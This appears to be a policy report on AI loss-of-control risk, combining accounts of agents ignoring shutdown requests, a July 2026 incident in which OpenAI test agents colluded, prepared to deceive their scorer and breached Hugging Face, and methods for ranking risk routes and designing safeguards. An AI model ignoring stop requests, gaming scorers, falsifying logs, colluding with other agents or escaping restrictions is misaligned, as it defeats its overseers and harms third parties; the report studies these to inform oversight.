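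In the real developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt doesn't explain all of them. Some agents wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi took the budget warning as a reason to apply its fix before the money ran out. In 18.5% of the failures, the agent agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing, which looks like a clerical error. A separate AI sorted the agents' explanations, which may not be the real causes of their behavior.

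The requests were also only messages. The agents had no off switch to disable, and in the two programming tests the researchers never ran the commands that the agents proposed. If an agent ignores a message, its operator can still end the program. The experiment therefore measures obedience, and disobedience is only an early step on the active route. Even so, a company that sent 10,000 such requests a year could expect about 200 failures at the average rate. The agents mostly wouldn't announce them, since most of the disobedient agents in the programming tests just carried on working.

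### When a model notices the test

If models can tell when they are being tested, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models had more commonly begun to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic's documentation: in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main behavioural tests, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. It did so especially often in scenarios about shutdown and highly autonomous work.

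This fits poorly with the "weakly implausible" verdict on situational awareness. However, the review covers models only up to mid-2025, and situational awareness involves more than recognising tests. A model can also wrongly suspect a test, or suspect one without changing its behaviour. Biyani and colleagues partly addressed the problem by building tests from real developer sessions, which AI judges had more trouble recognising as tests.

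In another test, AISI gave Mythos Preview ordinary research tasks, and the model did not start sabotaging the work. But when AISI gave it a history in which it appeared to have already started, it continued the sabotage twice as often as earlier models, mostly in ways that were hard to spot. A model that rarely takes the active route on its own may therefore still be dangerous if something else starts it on that route, such as a forged record or a mistake early in a long job.

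Anthropic also documented cases from its own use of earlier versions. In one case, the model got out of a restricted environment and then posted about it on public websites. In another, it was told to end one job and ended others too. Anthropic says that the final version is greatly improved but that such behaviour does not seem completely gone.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing targeted the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the largest known case of AI agents acting outside their instructions. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and on more than 70,000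 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Each had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the program can't be broken into this way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some of them discovered they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually did so.

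Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag without doing the task. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how they had obtained the flag. But they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would check this. They spent days preparing to deceive the scorer, by trying to substitute easier targets, interfere with the scoring and falsify the records of their own actions.

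The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. On 11 July about 700 agents joined, mainly to find information about the scorer. METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 of them were interested in the scorer. Many also hoped to find solutions to their tasks, and 21 reasoned about helping the other agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the tool OpenAI uses for security monitoring.

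Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI still hadn't realised that its own agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI got in touch when Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, to ask whether OpenAI was affected. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

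These agents don't fit the usual picture of an AI that fights to survive. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin or end their own runs, because the results might help others. When Hugging Face cut off access, several of the agents still running assumed that a password had expired or the service was overloaded, and two decided to wait.

The project survived when an agent with little of its computing budget left passed its notes to another with much more, which then directed the work of hundreds. OpenAI had already made one correction. In early July it investigated an outage that agents had caused, erased an earlier set of messages by moving to a new server, and restarted its tests on 7 July. By the next evening, new agents had found new ways to send messages. They had probably never heard of the correction and weren't defying it. They arrived at the same behaviour because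 they were similar models with similar tasks and access. Shutting down every agent involved wouldn't have prevented that.

The order of events is fairly certain because the two companies published their own accounts, but the counts of the agents' motives are less certain. There was too much material for three people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and about 5% of the agents involved were copies of that model. METR found errors in the model's work and can't rule out that it lied. OpenAI could also remove confidential details before publication, although METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

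### How much does the faulty test explain?

A sceptic could point out that the agents were told to attack software and that many of their tasks were impossible. OpenAI had also turned off the filters that normally block hacking, which METR thinks would probably have stopped many of the agents' steps. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mainly blames an internal research model that ran with reduced safeguards, and METR attributes about 95% of the agents to it. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never meant to release it. The model persisted and collaborated in the test even though the test didn't reward either behaviour.

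These conditions explain well why the agents looked for a way to cheat and found one another, but not why so many went on to attack a real company. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it, although METR found that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. Impossible tasks are also common outside laboratories. People ask for a bug fix that can't work or a report on data that don't exist, and an agent that responds by breaking into somebody's server would be a problem anywhere.

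We can therefore learn little from the incident about how often an ordinary customer's agent would do such a thing, but quite a lot about what a large group of capable agents can do once they start. It also shows how agents behave against a real organisation with real defences, which Uuk and colleagues could not find in any experiment. In a personal view published by Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot.

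Better isolation would have stopped this attack. In the same month, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the Singapore Consensus that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. But researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warn that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Both claims can be true, because isolation limits what an agent can reach but doesn't change its inclination to cheat.

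### Did people lose control?

The answer depends on the definition:

| Definition | Does the attack count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, read literally | OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents |
| Uuk and colleagues | Yes, for a time | OpenAI neither predicted nor steered what they did |
| RAND | Arguably | Oversight failed, but the consequences were far from catastrophic |
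| Institute for Security and Technology | Arguably | Hugging Face could lock the agents out, but nobody can undo the theft of data |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | No | Regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly |
| Von Wendt | No | Simple countermeasures worked |

Stix and colleagues would presumably class it as a deviation, since the losses were almost certainly far below their threshold of $1.4 billion.

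OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, but for 12 days after the first messages it didn't know that they had attacked anyone, so it lost oversight first. The stolen monitoring credentials are therefore important even though there were few of them. An agent that could use them to hide from OpenAI's security staff would have been much harder to stop. On the active route, hiding in this way is the step between disobedience and escape. METR did not examine what the agents did inside OpenAI after 13 July.

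### Other breaches, and the pauses

The Hugging Face incident was not an isolated case. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from tests or made up results. Such a list can't show how common the behaviour is, because nobody knows how many agents behaved well. AISI's report on an incident in its own cyber tests does allow an estimate, because it counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 4% and 14%, even for that one test. Unsanctioned actions alone show only that instructions didn't reliably direct the agents, which meets a literal reading of the EU's definition but none of the stricter ones.

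Axios also notes that Anthropic and Meta both admitted, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had broken into real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models breached three organisations, and that a malicious software package made by one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests. A faulty set-up probably explains more here than it does at Hugging Face, because an agent told to attack a practice target may hit a real one while following its instructions. These breaches are therefore weaker evidence of a wrong objective, but they are still evidence of poor oversight, since some of the tests dated back to April and Anthropic disclosed the breaches only at the end of July. Ending a test stops the agent, but it does not stop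 a package already installed on other people's computers.

The companies responded by stopping some of their work. OpenAI shut down the internal research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reports that the company also paused part of its training for two weeks. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

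Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI had to stop work again, ending that training run and pausing all other work in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI then shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

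OpenAI was able to stop the models, so they remained controllable by von Wendt's standard. But the September agent got out after OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its safeguards, and by November people were using GPT-6.2 Astra.

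## Can the routes be ranked by likelihood?

The active route is better documented because OpenAI's agents have already taken its early steps, whereas nobody has observed a country through 30 years of handing its decisions to machines. Better documentation doesn't make the active route more likely to end in a lasting loss of control. A government that can afford only a few safeguards would want to know which route is more likely, and researchers have two ways of calculating this. A conjunctive estimate multiplies the probabilities of all the steps on one route. A disjunctive estimate combines several routes to give the probability that at least one of them happens.

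### Multiplying the steps of one route

The best-known conjunctive estimate is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which divides the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The AI systems it covers can make plans and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, but they don't have to be AGI.

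| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
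| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last premise is mostly a value judgement, so someone who cares only about losing control can use the 5.4% figure, which leaves it out. Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities through the fourth premise gives a chance of about 14% that power-seeking AI does at least $1 trillion of damage by 2070. That much damage is roughly 700 times the threshold Stix and colleagues set for loss of control.

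Carlsmith put little weight on his exact overall estimate. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%.

An estimate like this should also change as its premises come true. By late 2026 companies were selling agents that could work for days and were competing hard to improve them, so one could reasonably treat the first two premises as settled. Carlsmith's other four probabilities would then give 9.9%, even if nobody had learned anything new about how hard alignment is.

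The chain is most useful for finding out where people disagree. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, to estimate the probability of each of the six premises. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three, including the difficulty of alignment (58% against his 40%). But they thought it much less likely that the damage would reach $1 trillion (25% against 65%) or that it would then grow into permanent disempowerment (5% against 40%). They gave the whole argument a 1% probability. Carlsmith and the superforecasters therefore disagree mainly about whether people would stop a misaligned AI in time, and further evidence that misalignment is common would do little to settle that.

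### Combining several routes

If Sotala is right that there are many separate routes to losing control, estimating the total risk means combining their probabilities. Suppose there are five routes, each with a 3% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.97^5, or 85.9%, so the chance of at least one is 14.1%. If they are mutually exclusive, so that one route rules out the others, the chances add up to 15%. If they always occur together, perhaps because they have the same cause, the total is 3%.

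The chance that at least one route leads to failure is at least the chance of the likeliest route and at most the sum of all the chances. For five routes at 3% each, that gives a range of 3% to 15%. The range becomes almost useless when the probabilities are larger, since five routes at 30% each could give a total anywhere from 30% to 100%.

The routes on the 2023 map fit none of these simple cases, because they can share early steps but exclude one another at the end. For instance, dependence on AI makes a takeover from within easier, but if one company's AI already rules the world, a rival agent has little chance of taking over.

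### Using both in a fault tree

Engineers often need to combine both calculations, so they use a fault tree. They put the failure they are worried about at the top and work down through its possible causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes any one of which is enough.

Suppose the failure is that a copy of a company's model runs somewhere the company can't stop it. For an agent to copy itself out, it must try (20% in a given year), its isolation must fail (10%) and security staff must not notice (50%). An AND gate multiplies these invented numbers to give 1%. Alternatively, thieves might seriously try to steal the model (50%) and succeed (4%), which gives 2%. An OR gate combines the two routes into just under 3% if they are independent. They probably aren't, because poor security would help both the agent and the thieves.

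*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes another use of fault trees, which is to find minimal cut sets. These are the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the event at the top of the tree. The agent's attempt, the failed isolation and the inattentive staff form one such set, and preventing any one of them would block that route. Engineers can find these sets without knowing any probabilities.

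*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree in which catastrophe has six necessary conditions, joined by AND gates. It must be possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself, people must build a "seed AI" that can start this process, and containment must fail. People must also fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI must not make its own goals safe, and nothing must deter it from acting on its unsafe goals. OR gates lower in the tree show alternatives, such as designing the seed AI from scratch or making a working copy of a human brain in software.

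Barrett and Baum didn't assign probabilities, because many of the values are highly uncertain. In places they weren't sure which gate to use, so they drew one labelled "AND/OR?". One such gate joins four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into the seed AI. Suppose each measure has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others. If one working measure is enough, safety fails only when all four fail, a chance of about 6%. If all four have to work, the chance of failure is about 94%. Better estimates of each measure's chance of failing wouldn't help much until someone found out how many of them have to work.

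Barrett and Baum's tree can't rank the routes for AI short of superintelligence, because every path in it passes through a superintelligence that could dominate the world. If such a machine were impossible, the tree would give the catastrophe at its top a probability of zero, however many weaker agents had escaped or payment systems had failed. One branch begins with an AI that is worse than people at most things but very good at programming and AI research, which is close to what von Wendt had in mind. But in the tree, this AI leads to the catastrophe only if it becomes superintelligent. Barrett and Baum also assume, for the purposes of the model, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, so loss of control is one of the causes in their tree rather than the event whose probability it would give.

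### What researchers thought in 2020

Another approach is to ask people who study the subject. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports the answers of 75 of the 135 researchers contacted in August 2020. Most of these researchers worked at organisations concerned with AI safety or governance.

The survey described five scenarios. In one, a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. Two came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*. In the first of these, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and in the second, AIs that have accidentally learned to seek influence cause a sudden breakdown. The other two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war made worse by AI. Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

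Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then say how likely each scenario was to have been the cause. Someone who thinks the overall risk is 1% and someone who thinks it is 50% could both answer 10% for war, but their answers would imply a 0.1% and a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe through war. The survey results therefore show how likely respondents thought the routes were relative to each other, but not how dangerous they thought any route was.

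The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Few researchers thought the five were about equally likely, though. The medians are close because people with opposite rankings balanced each other out. Almost all the respondents (96%) gave at least one scenario a chance of 10% or less, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For the hostile superintelligence scenario, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%.

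The respondents weren't confident either. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die).

Some respondents may also have interpreted the question slightly differently. The survey's definition of a catastrophe due to AI included any catastrophe that people could have avoided by handling AI differently. Taken literally, this includes a nuclear war that a well-behaved AGI would have prevented if anyone had built one. In the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one respondent remembered being unsure whether to count such cases, and the organisers agreed that they should have made this clear.

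A reader, Maxime Riche, used the medians to compare fields of research and calculated that work on cooperation would be about half as valuable as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke replied that the numbers couldn't support this comparison, partly because the scenarios overlap and better cooperation would probably make both war and misalignment less likely. Clarke is right about the calculation, but Riche sensibly answered that so much uncertainty is a reason to spread effort over several kinds of work.

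These answers are now mainly of historical interest because the researchers gave them more than two years before ChatGPT appeared and six years before the attack on Hugging Face. Their views had also been changing quickly, since 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the hostile superintelligence scenario after entering the field.

### How the list changes the answer

Dividing a route into more steps can lower its estimated probability even if nobody's beliefs change because, as Carlsmith notes, people may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% will give a five-step route at most a 59% chance and a 20-step route at most 12%, even if every step is nearly certain.

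People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If AI has already done $1 trillion of damage despite everyone's efforts, governments and companies have presumably handled it badly, which makes further failures more likely. A forecaster who forgets this will underestimate the later probabilities.

The superforecasters' answers may show this effect. Multiplying their median answers for the six premises gives about 0.2%, but they gave 1% for the whole argument. The choice of method alone changed the answer fivefold, though this doesn't prove a bias, because a product of medians needn't equal the median of the products.

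Carlsmith tried to guard against the problem by restating his argument with three premises, and again got about 5%. He doubts this proves much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also points out that fewer premises carry the opposite risk, since a single broad premise can hide several things that all have to go wrong.

A longer list of routes pushes the total probability up. Suppose someone assigns 1% to every route that isn't absurd, because 0.01% feels too precise. Five independent routes then give a total of about 5%, and 20 give about 18%. Splitting one route into four versions and giving each 1% also raises the total.

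Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less likely to come true. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1983 with professional forecasters. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although an invasion was only one of the things that could lead to a suspension. *Agentic Mess* and *A Friendly Face* are similarly more convincing than a bare statement that agents might get out of control, so a route can seem likelier just because someone has described it in detail.

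Routes that nobody lists are easy to forget. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons a car might not start. When the tree left out several major branches, people moved far too little of the missing probability to "all other problems". The researchers surveyed in 2020 did better, since "other scenarios" had the highest median, but most of the other scenarios they described had no public write-up.

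The omissions matter especially for AI short of AGI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) notes that many misaligned-AI scenarios assume at least human-level general intelligence, and argues that less powerful systems should be considered too. If few people have written about how such systems could cause a catastrophe, a total based on published scenarios will make them look safer than they are. Carlsmith partly allows for this. He calls his estimate a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, partly because systems that don't meet his conditions might also seek power, and he would add one or two percentage points for them.

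### Safeguards that fail together

Dung and Mai (2026) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the chance of disaster depends heavily on whether safeguards fail independently. Suppose a company has ten safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing, and disaster requires all ten to fail. If they fail independently, the chance of disaster is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

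Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI with seven conditions that might make them fail. Three techniques that fit easily into current training methods turned out to have most of their weaknesses in common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In a second technique, another AI does the rating. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. All three could fail if:

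- AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps
- a model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned
- later training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave in many other ways
- judging an answer is no easier than producing it
- good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations

A company that used all three techniques might therefore feel much safer than it was. Dung and Mai suggest pairing techniques with different weaknesses. For example, developers could combine debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, with methods that detect and change a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In their analysis, the only weakness the two approaches clearly share is that good behaviour might not carry over to new situations.

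Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical and rather rough. Their summary table marks one technique, iterated amplification, as free of problems with deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They call their work exploratory, and the table's ticks and crosses are not a basis for estimating probabilities.

Shared causes make it more likely that all of a company's safeguards fail together, but less likely that at least one of several routes happens, if the chance of each route stays the same. Suppose there is a 10% chance that standard training methods are badly flawed. If they are, each of five routes has a 21% chance of happening, and if they aren't, each has a 1% chance. Each route still has a 3% chance on average, but the chance of at least one is 11.3% instead of 14.1%.

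Blocking one of these routes completely would reduce the total only to 9.7%, while ensuring that the training methods were sound would reduce it to 4.9%. A government that worked on the top-ranked route could easily miss the flaw in training, because it doesn't appear on a list of routes.

### Ranking by embarrassment

Alex Lawsen's *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* (2023) ranks five scenarios by how ashamed people should be if they failed to prevent them, which doesn't require probabilities. The most embarrassing is that someone gets a model to help with a catastrophic terrorist attack. The second is that a model imitates an angry or malicious person and does something terrible in that role. The third is that society comes to rely on AI whose work it can no longer judge, although the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. The fourth is that an AI successfully pretends to be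 aligned. The least embarrassing is that a sudden leap in ability defeats safety work that had been going well.

Lawsen thinks that forecasts like Carlsmith's, which make a catastrophe depend on a series of claims, can miss important dangers. These forecasts focus on the incentives of the people involved, but people sometimes fail to solve easy problems too. If one person's mistake is enough to cause a catastrophe, everyone who could make that mistake has to avoid it. If 200 people could each make it and each has a 99% chance of avoiding it, the chance that all 200 avoid it is only about 13%.

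The attack on Hugging Face supports this argument, because OpenAI could have prevented it with better isolation, without a new theory of AI. A forecaster who reasoned only from OpenAI's incentives might have correctly concluded that the company had every reason to prevent such an attack.

But embarrassment doesn't measure likelihood. A failure is embarrassing if people saw it coming and could easily have prevented it, and those are also reasons to expect they will prevent it. Lawsen says the big laboratories were already working hard to stop terrorists from using their models, so the most embarrassing scenario could also be the least likely. The order is also subjective. A terrorist attack might embarrass a company more than it would a government that had never heard of the model.

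Lawsen expected critics to object that his order encourages people to work on easy problems while the hard ones remain. He replied that someone who plans to walk a tightrope across the Grand Canyon should still check the knots. This is a good reason not to neglect the easy problems, but it doesn't show how to divide a limited budget between easy and hard ones.

When a reader asked for a probability for each scenario, Lawsen said he was also interested in conditional probabilities, such as the chance that one scenario leads to disaster if people have fully solved another. Conditional probabilities would be more useful to a government than a ranking, because they would show whether closing one route leaves the others as dangerous as before.

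### Comparisons that need no estimate

A route can't be more likely than any of its parts. For example, an AI agent's escape from its developer is at least as likely as an escape followed by world takeover. For the same reason, a temporary loss of control over one system is at least as likely as a permanent loss that begins with it. These comparisons don't depend on any view about superintelligence. They give a government some reason to prepare for the smaller events first, as long as it remembers that the larger ones would do far more harm.

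This reasoning doesn't help with routes that aren't part of one another, such as an agent's escape and the gradual disempowerment of workers. Ranking those routes requires evidence about each step, and researchers have measured only some of the early steps. Biyani and colleagues counted how often agents ignored requests to stop, but nobody has a similar count of escaped agents that survived for a year or of societies that tried to take their decisions back from machines. Uuk and colleagues didn't even combine their eight verdicts into one estimate. A claim that escape is twice or half as likely as gradual disempowerment is therefore mostly opinion.

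## How do safety engineers and emergency planners use the maps?

Safety engineers can compare routes by asking what would interrupt each one, even if they don't know how likely the routes are. A hospital can install fire doors without knowing whether a fire is more likely to start in the kitchen or the laundry, because the doors slow a fire from either place.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, chose this approach after considering a numerical one. Cyberattack analysts can divide an attack into standard steps and estimate each one from decades of records. For loss of control, there are no agreed steps and no catastrophic cases to count, and tests of what models are inclined to do are too immature to provide the numbers.

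Carlucci and colleagues also decided against fault trees, which trace an accident back to parts that failed. In the invented payments failure, every bank's agent worked as designed, so an engineer looking for a broken part wouldn't find one. They wanted methods that examine how the parts of a system control one another.

### How System-Theoretic Process Analysis works

The best known of these methods is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT. Engineers in safety-critical industries have used it for many years. It treats every accident as a loss of control, meaning a failure to keep the system within safe limits.

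*Engineering a Safer World*, an essay named after Leveson's 2012 book, lists four abilities that any controller needs, whether it is a person, a machine or a government department: sensing what is happening, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting. For example, an AI company senses what its agents are doing mainly through logs, so if an agent forges its logs, the company can't see what that agent is doing.

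STPA has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, and the hazards (conditions inside the system that could lead to those losses).
2. Draw who controls what, including the orders that controllers give and the information that comes back to them.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. An order may be unsafe if the controller doesn't give it when it is needed, gives it when it isn't, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it in force for too long or too short a time.
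4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about, and how a correct order could still fail.

### A hospital runs short of saline

Suppose an AI orders a hospital's supplies and a supply manager oversees it. The loss to prevent is harm to patients, and one hazard is too little saline on the wards. The hospital uses 400 bags a day, has 1,600 in stock and waits three days for a delivery. The AI normally places an order every morning, but the manager can override it by switching to manual ordering.

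One morning, with no deliveries on the way, the AI stops ordering saline. The stock will last four days and a delivery takes three, so the manager has one day to notice and place an order herself. A weekly stock report, even an accurate one, could reach her too late.

Her decision to switch to manual ordering can go wrong in each of the ways STPA lists. She might never make the switch, or make it on the second day. She might switch back before anyone has repaired the fault. She might also switch unnecessarily on a holiday weekend, when nobody is available to place the orders by hand. The last step of the analysis asks four questions about how the hospital could run out:

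| Question | What might happen | What would interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the manager choose wrongly despite correct information? | She sees that the AI has missed an order but waits, because it has always caught up before | A rule that staff order by hand as soon as the AI misses an order |
| Did she get faulty information? | Her screen counts planned deliveries as stock | A separate count from scanners on the shelves |
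| Did her order fail to take effect? | The switch to manual ordering works only after an overnight update | A direct telephone line to the wholesaler |
| Did the supply fail to respond? | The wholesaler has promised its remaining saline to other hospitals | A reserve shared with nearby hospitals |

The table doesn't give the reason the AI stopped ordering. It may have forecast demand badly, a hacker may have changed its settings, or its training may have taught it to treat unspent money as success. The shelf scanners would reveal the shortage in all three cases, so the hospital has a good reason to buy them even without knowing which cause is most likely.

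An AI that wanted to hide the shortage could weaken this safeguard by changing the scanner records, so the hospital should keep those records where the AI can't edit them. The AI might also keep control of the ordering account after the manager tries to take over, which is another answer to the fourth question. One analysis can cover both an ordinary fault and an early step on the active route, although the second needs stronger safeguards.

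### What the STPA papers found

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, looked for ways that advanced AI could defeat the people overseeing it. (This is Steve Barrett, not the Barrett of the 2016 fault tree.) They examined each part of the simplest arrangement, in which people oversee a working system that contains an AI. The overseers may think more slowly than the AI or know less. Their organisation may depend on the AI too much to turn it off, or regulators may never have set any limits for them to enforce.

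The team produced a table of prompts that engineers can apply to their own systems, and demonstrated it on AI agents that monitor chats for a national intelligence agency. In one entry, about a kill switch, the AI is misaligned and obeys orders only when they don't interfere with its own goals. The overseers don't know this, so they let it keep running.

Barrett and colleagues left out systems with several interacting agents, AI that modifies itself, AI that acts as the controller, and people who deliberately subvert control. This omits much of what the 2023 map was meant to show, including its multipolar scenarios and the self-improvement that leads to a single dominant AI. The team also did not compare their method with others, though they cite a 2025 study by Simon Mylius in which STPA identified causes that unstructured analysis may miss.

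Barrett and colleagues leave open whether STPA would work for AGI or superintelligence. A chief executive already oversees an organisation that knows far more than she does, and engineers have applied STPA to arrangements like that. But they acknowledge that AI may be able to deceive people at a speed and scale that employees can't match. If the analysis turns up no workable way to control a proposed system, they think that result is useful too, because the designers will then know not to build the system.

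Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They assumed the company already isolated at least some of its agents, monitored them and had people review their code. They still identified eight hazards, including safeguards that don't match what the model can actually do.

One of their main findings is that a correct intervention can fail because it comes too late. The public sources describe a 30-minute delay in monitoring, during which an agent making one change every ten seconds could make 180 changes.

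They also used two related methods. One, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, examines the plans for a system to see what they leave out. Carlucci and colleagues applied it to AI companies' published safety frameworks, laws and other public documents. They couldn't find out who writes the rules on access, who assesses catastrophic risks, who can pause or restrict a model, or who reports incidents. The documents named someone with the authority to expand a model's use inside the company, but nobody with the authority to reduce it.

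These are gaps in the public record, and the companies may well have people doing all of these jobs. But outsiders can't check whether a company has someone responsible for stopping a dangerous deployment. Carlucci and colleagues want companies either to publish the missing information or to explain why their frameworks make sense without it.

Analysts use the other method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, to look for danger in the ordinary variation of people's work. For example, code reviewers might spend 20 minutes on each change in January and five minutes in December, without anyone deciding to lower the standard. Carlucci and colleagues found that such variation can gradually make safeguards less accurate and less independent. The method therefore suits the slow routes better than a search for one wrong decision does.

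All three methods depend on judgement. Two teams could draw different diagrams of the same company and find different hazards, as Carlucci and colleagues admit. A diagram can also go out of date because the AI it describes changes the company. *Engineering a Safer World* points out that AI can act on any level of the hierarchy meant to control it. If a company automates its research, for instance, it will have fewer employees who could notice a problem and report it.

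### Limiting what the AI can reach

The Loss of Control Playbook takes the simpler approach of restricting the AI's surroundings. Stix and colleagues would ideally set limits based on a model's abilities, but researchers disagree about which abilities are enough to cause loss of control, what smaller skills they consist of and how strong each must be. They don't even agree whether an AI must be able to copy itself for autonomous replication to be a danger. And no one knows how to judge a combination of moderate abilities.

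Stix and colleagues therefore concentrate on three things that people can decide now:

- **Deployment context** is the job an AI does and the place where it does it. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps to choose the army's targets.
- **Affordances** are the means of acting that its surroundings offer, such as internet access or a connection to an ordering system.
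- **Permissions** are what it may do with those means. An AI might be able to open a social media site and read it, but not be allowed to post.

The hospital's AI needs a connection to the wholesaler, but not access to the payroll or patients' records. The hospital could let it order up to 600 bags of saline a day and require a person's approval to cancel a contract. The hospital could see that access to the payroll was unnecessary without knowing whether the AI was capable of embezzlement.

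Stix and colleagues single out critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as areas where a malfunction could have especially severe effects. Before using AI there, an organisation should check whether a failure could spread to connected systems. Stix and colleagues would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

These limits interrupt many versions of the active route, but they do less to prevent dependence. An AI that assesses benefit claims needs access to them, and a government agency can come to rely on it completely without giving it any unnecessary permissions. To prevent that, the restriction would have to apply to the agency rather than the AI, by requiring it to keep enough trained staff to assess claims themselves.

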